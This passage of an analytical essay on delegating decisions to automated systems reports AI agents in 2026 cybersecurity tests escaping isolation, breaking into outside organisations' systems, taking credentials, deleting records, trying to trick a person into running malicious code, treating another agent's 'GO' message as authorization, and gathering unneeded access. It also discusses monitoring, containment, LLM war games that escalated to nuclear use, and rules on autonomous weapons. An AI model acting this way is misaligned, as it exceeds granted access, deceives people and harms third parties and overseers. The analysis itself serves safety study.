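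The history of Auto GCAS also shows that withholding authority from an automated system can lead to deaths. Shapiro writes that the system was fully functional by the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because of a flawed analysis of accidents. In 2003, Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had left out pilots' flight hours. When he included them, he saw that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or could not react at all. The laboratory says that 75% of F-16 fatalities involve flying a working aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of those. Nobody seems to have counted the pilots who died that way in the roughly 20 years before F-16s got the system.

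### What the successes share

These four systems have narrow tasks, limited authority and fallbacks. People also get enough feedback to measure at least some of the systems' errors.

| System | Task | Limit on its authority | Fallback | Source of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Driving passengers | Mapped areas, and no freeways in the studies | The car stops | Compulsory crash reports |
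| MASAI's AI | Assigning one reader or two | It can't clear or diagnose anyone | A radiologist reads every mammogram | Cancers that appear later |
| TCAS | Keeping aircraft apart | Instructions to climb or descend | The crew looks out of the window | Flight recorders and radar |
| Auto GCAS | Avoiding the ground | A few seconds of control | The pilot can override it | Test flights and recorded recoveries |

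They don't meet these conditions equally well. Driving is a much broader task than avoiding the ground, and stopping isn't always safe, as the Cruise accident showed. Feedback in breast screening takes up to two years, but it comes for women whose mammograms looked normal as well as for those called back.

Four successes can't prove that every condition on this list is necessary, and meeting only some of them isn't enough. MCAS also had a narrow task, but Boeing had not properly tested whether pilots could serve as the fallback.

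### Medicine, policing and war

Some medical tasks meet these conditions. *Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where software looks for particular signs in an image. A family doctor seeing a patient with headaches has a broader task. If the patient never returns, the doctor may not learn whether she recovered, went to another hospital or died, so nobody can measure how often software advising that doctor is wrong. A health service could still delegate parts of the work, such as checking prescriptions for dangerous combinations, if a pharmacist reviewed the doubtful cases.

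Feedback is a particular problem in policing because where police patrol affects where crime is recorded. Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug dealing, but software sends 80 patrols to the first and 20 to the second. If each patrol makes one arrest, the records will show four times as much dealing in the first district, and the software will seem to have been right. Sending more patrols there would strengthen the false result. A narrow task, such as matching number plates to a list of stolen cars, is easier to check because an officer can look up the owner before stopping anyone. When the decision is whom to arrest or shoot, no such check is possible once the officer has acted.

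War meets the conditions least often. Enemies change their behaviour to fool the software, so an error rate measured in peacetime may be useless in battle. Armies also often can't find out who was in a building they destroyed. Shooting down incoming missiles is the best candidate for delegation, because the task is narrow and people may be too slow to do it. But when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq, their crews were a weak fallback because the Army had trained them to trust the system.

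### When a lower average is not enough

Good average results can hide a risk of correlated failure, since one bad update can reach a whole fleet of cars overnight. Waymo's software also changed over the years in which its cars drove 271.3 million miles, so their safety record doesn't guarantee that the next version will be as safe. Waymo accepts this, and uses a separate safety case to decide whether a version is ready. It then checks that decision against the crash record.

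Delegation can also shift risk from some people to others, even when it lowers the average risk. Suppose a machine takes over all 100,000 decisions in the invented health service. It makes better decisions than people for most patients, but worse ones for a minority who rarely appeared in its training data.

| Patients | Decisions | Errors by people | Errors by the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 90,000 | 1,350 | 720 |
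| Minority | 10,000 | 150 | 400 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,500 | 1,120 |

Total errors fall by a quarter, while the minority's errors more than double. If the service can tell the groups apart, it should delegate only decisions about the majority, which would cut total errors to 870. That helps everyone, but managers who looked only at the average would miss it.

The benefits of the real systems seem to be fairly widely shared. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists, so its passengers' safety doesn't seem to come at the expense of people outside the car. In MASAI, the gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and breast densities.

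Finally, someone has to be accountable for the deaths that still occur. A court can punish a reckless driver, and a regulator can suspend a robotaxi company's permit. Responsibility is much less clear when a hospital blames its software supplier for an error and the supplier blames the hospital's data. Leaving no one accountable is unfair to the victim's family. It also gives organisations little reason to measure or fix their machines' mistakes, so a low error rate may not last.

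If a system would save ten patients a year, rejecting it because nobody could be blamed for its mistakes would mean ten more deaths a year. It would be better to decide who is liable, and who can switch the system off, before anyone uses it.

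## Harm from access that nobody granted

Collision avoidance and breast screening were safe to delegate because the systems had limits, but such limits work only if a system stays within them. The main objection to the argument about authority is that a capable system could get access nobody gave it, or influence people who hold the authority it lacks. Restricting what the system may do would then no longer limit the harm it can cause. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers.

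### What a system may do and what it can do

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes what a system can do from what it is permitted to do. A program that ranks emergency patients might be permitted only to write a list. If its login also works on the dispatch system, it can send ambulances too. If it can find a password or deceive a dispatcher, it can do things nobody thought to forbid.

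Sienicki and Sienicki describe a "capability-control gap", the capability of AI systems minus people's combined ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They acknowledge that nobody can calculate the gap, because neither quantity has an agreed measure. They add that a widening gap may be safe if the safeguards had plenty of margin, and that a constant gap may already be dangerous.

The earlier formula for total harm leaves out harm from ungranted access, which needs a term of its own:

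R × b × v

R is the number of runs people start, where a run is one attempt at a task. The chance that a run gets into something it was never given access to is b, and v is the average harm when that happens. Unlike the machine's share of harm in the earlier formula, this term doesn't disappear when people delegate no decisions to the machine, because an agent that decides nothing about patients could still break into a hospital's records. People choose how many runs to start, but a more capable model may raise b and v even if they delegate no new decisions.

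### What the agents reached

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software weaknesses. It had tried to isolate the agents from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got out anyway and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's.

The agents were looking for answers to their test. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data, and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, and the break-in didn't improve their scores.

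OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported break-ins at three organisations, and a later Anthropic assessment added a fourth incident.

| Model | What it reached | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company with the same name as the fictional target | It took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records |
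| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 outside computers, then a security company's database | It took the company's credentials and used them |
| An internal research model | Another company's systems | It broke in, but stopped when it recognised that they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Other third-party systems | Anthropic has not yet studied this case as closely |

Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic searched. At that rate, a million similar runs would produce about 43 break-ins. The true rate in those tests may have been higher, because the search missed some runs. The rate should be much lower in ordinary use, where people don't ask the model to attack a computer and the usual safeguards are on.

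None of these incidents is known to have injured anyone. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that an OpenAI agent also hacked an Australian national healthcare database while doing research. If an agent changed a patient's recorded allergies, even by accident, it could kill the patient, even though nobody had delegated the patient's care to it.

### What the companies changed

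According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic for several weeks. OpenAI also isolated its test computers more strictly and extended its monitoring of what models write as they reason. After the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes new software that blocks an attempt to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also asked outside testers to cut off internet access by default and to tell the model which systems are off limits.

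OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitoring using what it learned from this breach, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the monitoring would catch a different incident.

An alarm is also useless if nobody acts on it. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the internet without permission, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. The independent researchers at METR and Redwood Research could not investigate those signs because OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026).

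Anthropic had even less warning. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing, and the fourth incident, from January, became known only in August. A congressional letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar objected that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

### Reaching authority through people

A system that cannot take an action itself might get a person to take it. Thierry's faked attack on a nuclear power is an extreme example. A more modest one comes from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions, including trying to trick a human into running malicious code. *AI Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions in UK Cyber Tests* (Jungco, 2026) also reports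 deception. In the case involving Mythos 5, the testers had not given the model permission to attack anyone, although Anthropic notes that they had deliberately given it internet access.

An attempted trick is much weaker evidence than a successful one. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes their prediction that AI won't excel at persuading people against their own interests. It cites a study in which GPT-4 usually out-argued people in one-on-one debates when it could personalise its arguments. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to persuasion tests in which participants had little or nothing to lose.

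Tricking someone may not require that kind of persuasion, because a dispatcher who installs what she thinks is a routine update believes she is doing her job.

An agent can also act on permission from another agent that had no authority to give it. One of OpenAI's agents wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead, describing the message as "authorization". Other agents refused to take part, and one objected that a plan to email a dataset's owner for access was manipulative.

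### Whether people had delegated the access after all

The companies had given these agents a great deal of authority before anything went wrong. They supplied tools and network connections, asked the agents to attack computers, and left off safeguards that customers' versions have. They also let the agents work alone for long periods, about 10 to 34 hours in Anthropic's runs. Evgeny Zaretskov, a security executive quoted by ITPro, says that a company using an agent has "decided what authority to give it" and remains accountable.

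On this view, the argument about authority still holds, and the companies should have delegated less. OpenAI's later tests offer some support. When OpenAI ran a model with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

Anthropic's incidents fit this explanation fairly well. The agents used access that nobody had blocked, and Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. Anthropic had also stated in its prompts that there was no internet access, but this described the environment and didn't forbid using the internet. It didn't specify in any of the prompts which systems were off limits. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a commentary by a manager at a security firm, describes this as instructions setting one boundary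 while the technology enforced another.

Clearer limits would probably have helped with Opus 4.7. When Anthropic replayed parts of the model's runs with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, it went ahead much less often. Unclear limits are a weaker explanation for what Mythos 5 did. Making it clearer that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

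Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It later concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their task recklessly. The revision is more credible because it reflects worse on Anthropic's models than the first explanation did.

The OpenAI case is a bigger problem for the argument about authority. OpenAI had tried to withhold internet access, and the agents got around the restriction using previously unknown flaws. Anyone who calls this delegation has to count every undiscovered flaw in a barrier as a grant of authority. The argument would then be true by definition and wouldn't help anyone judge how much authority is safe.

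Hugging Face had not delegated anything to OpenAI's agents either. Somebody at OpenAI had started the runs, so human choices still mattered, but Hugging Face did not make them. A hospital that refused to use AI could be harmed in the same way. Keeping decisions with its own staff would protect patients from errors by its own software, but not from an agent that somebody else is running.

This is the best reason to limit capability as well as permission. OpenAI now says it will pace capabilities when necessary to keep its safeguards ahead of them, and Anthropic wants a verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace. There may not be much time to set such limits. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (interval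 1.5 to 2.8).

But better isolation might have stopped all of these incidents, so they don't prove that capability has to be limited. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software can also help the hospital repair them. Slowing development is more attractive if isolation keeps failing, or if so many people can run a capable model that nobody can ensure they all isolate it.

### Whether power has to be granted

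Narayanan and Kapoor trust ordinary caution more than their critics do. In passages quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they argue that a system would have to perform reliably in less critical work "long before" anyone gave it access to consequential decisions, and that a system that took commands too literally would fail in that earlier work. They expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be worth using, and they regard deception by AI as an engineering problem.

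The reply says people are already skipping these steps. The US military uses AI widely, and some people let it answer email they haven't read. Developers in a race may accept errors that a cautious business would not. These points are about people granting authority too easily, and they are compatible with the original argument about delegation.

The reply goes further, arguing that intelligence tends to bring power. It concedes that powerful people aren't always the cleverest, but says they hire clever people, and an AI system could hire both people and other AI systems. To do that, the system would need someone to give it money or a way to obtain it. Mythos 5's run is a small example of how this might go. The model needed to pay for something, tried several ways of getting funds without success, and then found a free alternative.

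Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a system may acquire extra resources and freedom of action even if nobody asked it to, because these are useful for many goals. They stress that this depends on the system and its constraints, and doesn't mean that every capable AI must seek power. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task.

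Narayanan and Kapoor assume that testing comes before dangerous access, and the incidents do show a gap in that reasoning, because the harm happened during the tests. But the damage was limited, and both companies stopped work and changed their practices, which is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to behave.

More evidence could narrow this dispute. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly over causes and forecasts, and much less over values. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both considered human extinction unacceptable, but disagreed about how fast AI capability will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. Podcast guests are hardly a representative sample, but events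 can help to answer the questions that divided them.

The case for relying on ordinary control would be stronger if increasingly capable agents stayed inside well-built barriers for years while skilled testers encouraged them to escape. If agents kept escaping after repairs, that would be a reason to limit their capability instead. OpenAI's agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the service they had exploited. But the staff in charge of the repair had not understood the full extent of the problem, so this was not a fair test of a barrier designed to hold such agents.

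It also matters whether newer models keep to their limits more reliably. In one simulation of an incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A continued fall towards zero would support Narayanan and Kapoor's case, especially if it also appeared outside simulations. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so their behaviour on real systems could be better or worse.

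A year without reported break-ins would be reassuring only if companies had searched thoroughly. After its first search missed the January incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as the four it already knew about.

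## Rules that keep machines from deciding to use force

Companies can try to stop AI systems from taking authority nobody gave them, and governments can promise not to give them that authority. A *human-only rule* is a law, policy or contract term that bars an automated system from making a specified decision. Several governments have accepted such a rule for launching nuclear weapons, but they still disagree about whether other weapons need one.

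### What Petrov decided

In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was responsible for judging whether missile warnings were real before they went up the chain of command. He could not launch missiles himself. On the night of 26 September, computers showed one American missile launch, then four more. Petrov treated the warning as a malfunction. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently misidentified sunlight on clouds as rocket engines.

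If Petrov had passed the warning on, people would still have decided whether to retaliate, but they would have had only minutes to decide, based on a false alarm. A rule that only people may launch missiles would still have allowed the Soviet Union to replace him with a computer that forwarded every alarm.

Most warnings of a nuclear attack are likely to be false because attacks are so rare. Suppose a warning system gives one false alarm every ten years and never misses an attack, and the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 each year. About 99% of its warnings will be false. If better software cut false alarms to one a century, about 91% of warnings would still be false, but the officers on duty would have seen so few false alarms that they might well believe the next one.

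The Soviet Union also built a system, Perimeter, that came closer to delegating the launch decision. *The Dead Hand* (David Hoffman, 2009) describes how it was meant to guarantee retaliation if a first strike killed the country's leaders. The leaders would activate it in a crisis, and its sensors would look for nuclear explosions. If it detected explosions and then lost contact with the leadership, a small crew in a deep bunker could fire rockets that broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered leaving out the crew but decided against it.

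Perimeter's crew were humans in the loop, but cut off in a bunker, they would have known little beyond what the system's instruments showed. Still, a decent argument for Perimeter is that leaders who are sure their country can retaliate after their deaths have less reason to launch on a warning that may be false.

### What governments have promised about nuclear weapons

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep people involved in nuclear decisions, and it made a similar promise that year in a joint paper with Britain and France. In November 2024, the White House announced that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed that people should stay involved in these decisions. Congress wrote a related policy into the annual defence act for fiscal year 2025.

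| Text | Operative words | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | Which actions count as critical |
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | "Human control and involvement" in the same kinds of action | How much involvement is enough |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Warning and advice before the decision |
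| US defence act for 2025 | "Positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions | Warning and advice before the decision |

The two texts from 2022 are broader than the later ones because they include the word "informing." They cover work like Petrov's, at least if a government considers that work critical. The Biden–Xi wording covers only the decision itself, so a president who ordered a launch because an AI system had misread satellite data would not violate it.

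None of these is a treaty. The defence act is a law, but the passage on AI states a policy and attaches no penalty.

Banning AI from warning systems altogether could also be dangerous, because software that compares several sensors might catch a false alarm that one tired officer would pass on. The difficulty is using the software without letting its output decide whether a warning is real. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a war-gaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who never questioned where their data came from. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and much harder to see what it is based on. The false report about a Chinese ship's cargo shows how far such an assessment can get before anyone checks it.

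By the American account, the United States and China extended the principle beyond nuclear weapons in November 2026. After a summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

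The first rule covers every military decision but requires only that a person be involved, which could mean that someone switched the system on. The second prohibits autonomy only for major actions, and a drone that picks out and kills one soldier may not count as major. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. According to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", and the White House did not answer a request for more detail.

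### War games with language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see what they would do in a crisis. Each of five models played eight countries at once, in simulations lasting 14 turns. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some got into arms races. In rare cases, they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, which its developer had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, behaved worst.

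Newer models have not been more peaceful. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model chose from options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or made a concession, though some reduced the level of violence.

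The 95% figure doesn't estimate the chance that a real crisis would turn nuclear. Payne designed the crises to be severe and made nuclear strikes available every turn. The models lost nothing when an imaginary city was destroyed, and they may have learned from fiction and strategy games that such stories end in war. No humans played the same games, so the results can't show whether people would have been more careful. Twenty-one games between three models is also a small sample of what language models might do, especially as developers replace them every few months.

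The games are still useful evidence against the assumption that models trained on human writing absorb the human reluctance to use nuclear weapons. This matters when models advise people, since no government has proposed letting a chatbot launch weapons. A more informative experiment would give human players a model's advice in some games but not in others, and count how often the advice changed their choices. Dratsch and colleagues did something similar with radiologists reading mammograms.

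### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

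The directive doesn't require a person to choose each target. Suppose a commander sends a drone to hunt enemy radars in a 10-kilometre square for two hours. She has judged that the square contains enemy radars and few civilians, that this will stay true for two hours, and that the software recognises radars well. The drone then chooses which radar to attack. Her judgment about the mission can be enough to satisfy the directive. The US government has explained that the appropriate level of human judgment depends on the weapon and the situation, so there is no fixed minimum.

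The directive does require developers to test such a weapon under realistic conditions. The weapon must be able to finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. Senior officials have to review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the military fields them. These requirements address errors that Scharre warned about, such as a fault that keeps repeating because nobody can stop it.

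Weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them. This makes sense for fast incoming missiles, though the Patriot shootings in Iraq show that a supervising operator is sometimes a weak safeguard. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need, which could be most of the time during a war.

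The Pentagon can also rewrite a directive without asking Congress, which makes it easier to change than a law. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability, judgment and skills as the military adopts AI. Frudd reported in November that neither had passed. Meanwhile, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

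### Two more years of talks in Geneva

In November 2026, governments met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. The meeting was the seventh review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already covers weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year.

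They agreed instead to two more years of talks. A group of government experts will work on an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form, according to A News. It could become a binding protocol or a non-binding document.

The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, recorded how the text shrank during the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes these steps among others:

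| Time | What the experts would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Work on an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Around 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

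Russia objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", so both terms were dropped. Løvold blames both Washington and Moscow. But according to RBC-Ukraine's summary of the Guardian's report, diplomats who spoke to the newspaper accused the Russians of deliberately stalling and said the American delegation looked for a statement everyone could accept.

The United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). The Insider, a Russian outlet that also relays the Guardian's reporting, says Britain, France, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Turkey wanted a non-binding political commitment. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had instead proposed starting negotiations.

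It is hard to say exactly how many countries want a treaty. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 supporters and about a dozen opponents. But the group counted only a little over 95 countries that spoke up for a treaty at the conference. A News reports that 163 states backed a UN resolution in October calling for negotiations on an instrument, though a state can vote for an instrument without wanting it to be binding. By any of these counts, a large majority wanted more than the conference agreed to.

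Russia's stated reason is that international humanitarian law, the law of war, already governs these weapons. Some other delegates also thought existing law was enough. They have a point, because armies must already distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take precautions, whether a person or a program picks the target. A rule about results also allows machines that protect civilians better than soldiers do. If a missile with good sensors hits fewer civilians when it chooses its own aim point, requiring a person to choose it would lead to more civilian deaths.

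A rule about results works only if someone can measure them, which is often impossible in war. Existing law also doesn't specify how much of the decision a person must make. The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires. For example, a sensor can't determine whether a farmhouse is worth attacking, because that depends on what else the army could attack and how many people might be inside.

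National interests probably matter as much as legal arguments. The countries most opposed to a treaty are among the leading developers of these weapons, and each would worry that its rivals might cheat. The American position was also less consistent than Bessent's account of the summit suggests. In September, according to RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates removed a UN draft's requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. Two months later, the US delegation told the Geneva conference that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control, but it still wouldn't support a binding rule.

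Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any single country can veto an agreement. Governments did this for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The UN General Assembly is another possible forum. However, the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine or cluster munitions treaties, and a ban on autonomous weapons without them would leave out the armies most likely to use such weapons. It might still discourage arms makers in other countries and make the weapons harder to sell.

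### What the Red Cross wants to prohibit

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that directly target people, A News reports. The ICRC contrasts unpredictable weapons with a bullet, whose path the shooter can foresee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

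Other autonomous weapons would remain legal within limits. In a 2021 position paper, the ICRC suggested restricting what they may attack, where and for how long they may operate, and how many attacks they may make. It also wanted people to be able to supervise them and switch them off in time. These limits closely match the terms in Scharre's measure of damage potential. A weapon that carries two missiles and operates for ten minutes over open sea can do only limited damage, even if its software performs badly.

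The proposal would allow a battery that shoots down missiles automatically but prohibit a drone that searches a town for men with rifles. This distinction is sensible because a man with a rifle may be a soldier, a soldier trying to surrender, or a farmer guarding his sheep, while a missile looks much the same whoever fires it.

The line between targeting objects and targeting people gets harder to apply when people are inside the target. A weapon that attacks tanks also kills their crews, and one that attacks pickup trucks may in effect be targeting fighters. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, tries to address this by calling for a ban on weapons that target people "by design or in practice". Someone would then have to decide how many attacks on pickup trucks count as targeting people in practice.

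A treaty like this would not have prevented the worst cases involving AI in targeting. At Minab, people approved the strike on the school, and Israeli officers reportedly approved the names that Lavender produced. Neither case involved an autonomous weapon as the diplomats in Geneva define it. The requirement that the United States and Russia removed in September addressed the problem more directly, but it would have helped only if the person checking the target had the time and information to find a mistake.

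### Anthropic's contract terms

A supplier can also require its customer to leave decisions about using force to humans. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon later asked to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the talks broke down in February 2026.

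Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) He stressed that the company wanted to help defend democracies and had already put its models on classified networks. He considered partly autonomous weapons vital and thought fully autonomous ones might also prove critical, but argued that today's AI is "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. He said the Pentagon had turned down an offer to work together on making the technology more reliable.

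Weizenbaum thought people should keep making some decisions however good machines become, whereas Amodei's objection is about error rates and would disappear if the models improved enough. His company would then have to decide what counts as reliable enough, and the Pentagon objects to a company deciding that.

The government's concern is who commands the military. Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that authority and operational control belong to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Officials also worry that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that soldiers might die as a result.

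The two sides describe the restrictions differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained on CNBC that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic talks about. The Congressional Research Service notes that Anthropic's general usage policy prohibits using its models to develop or design weapons, so Michael may be referring to that policy rather than the terms under negotiation.

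After the talks failed, the government declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, a label it normally reserves for companies linked to foreign adversaries. Hegseth issued the formal designations on 3 March under two laws. Anthropic challenged both, and the courts reached different conclusions.

| | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement statute | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
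| Ruling | For Anthropic, in August | For the government, 2–1, on 25 September |
| Must the company have bad intentions? | Yes | No |
| View of the government's case | Unlawful retaliation for public criticism | A reasonable judgment about security |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The appeals court in Washington asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. It cited an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions, and a warning from Anthropic that a possible operation would break its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought FASCSA also required malice.

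The government gave up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude once it was in use. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request. They argued that the Pentagon had announced its decision before finding reasons for it, and that punishing a company for its safeguards would discourage other companies from having them, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 18 November, the government opposed the request, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing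 Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed similar rulings before.

The government is right that it is odd for a private company to decide how a country fights. Voters can't remove Anthropic's directors, and a company could just as easily refuse something that would save lives. But nobody has to sell a product for a purpose it isn't fit for. A maker of car brakes, for example, could reasonably decline to supply them for aircraft. The Pentagon could have bought from someone else, and it is much less clear why it also needed to bar its contractors from using Claude on military work.

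A contract term is a weak way to reserve decisions to use force for humans. It covers only one supplier's product, so a customer can avoid it by switching to a competitor with looser terms. The supplier may also have trouble finding out what a customer does on a classified network. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. That use may not have broken either exception, but outsiders cannot check.

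### Whether an outsider could tell that a person decided

Nuclear treaties have worked partly because countries can count missile silos by satellite and warheads by inspection, but satellite images can't show whether a person or a machine chose a target. The same drone might wait for an operator's approval or attack by itself, depending on a setting, and the damage would look the same. According to A News, public information often doesn't establish how far people were involved in a particular attack.

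Physical evidence can sometimes show how much control people had over a strike. If a drone hits a moving vehicle while jamming blocks every radio link, nobody approved that target at the last moment, though someone may have chosen it earlier. If the wreckage contains no receiver, nobody could have called the weapon off. Outsiders can also use the earlier calculation of review time. If an army strikes 1,000 targets in a day and is known to have about 20 people who can approve them, each target got less than half an hour of one person's time, even if all 20 worked around the clock.

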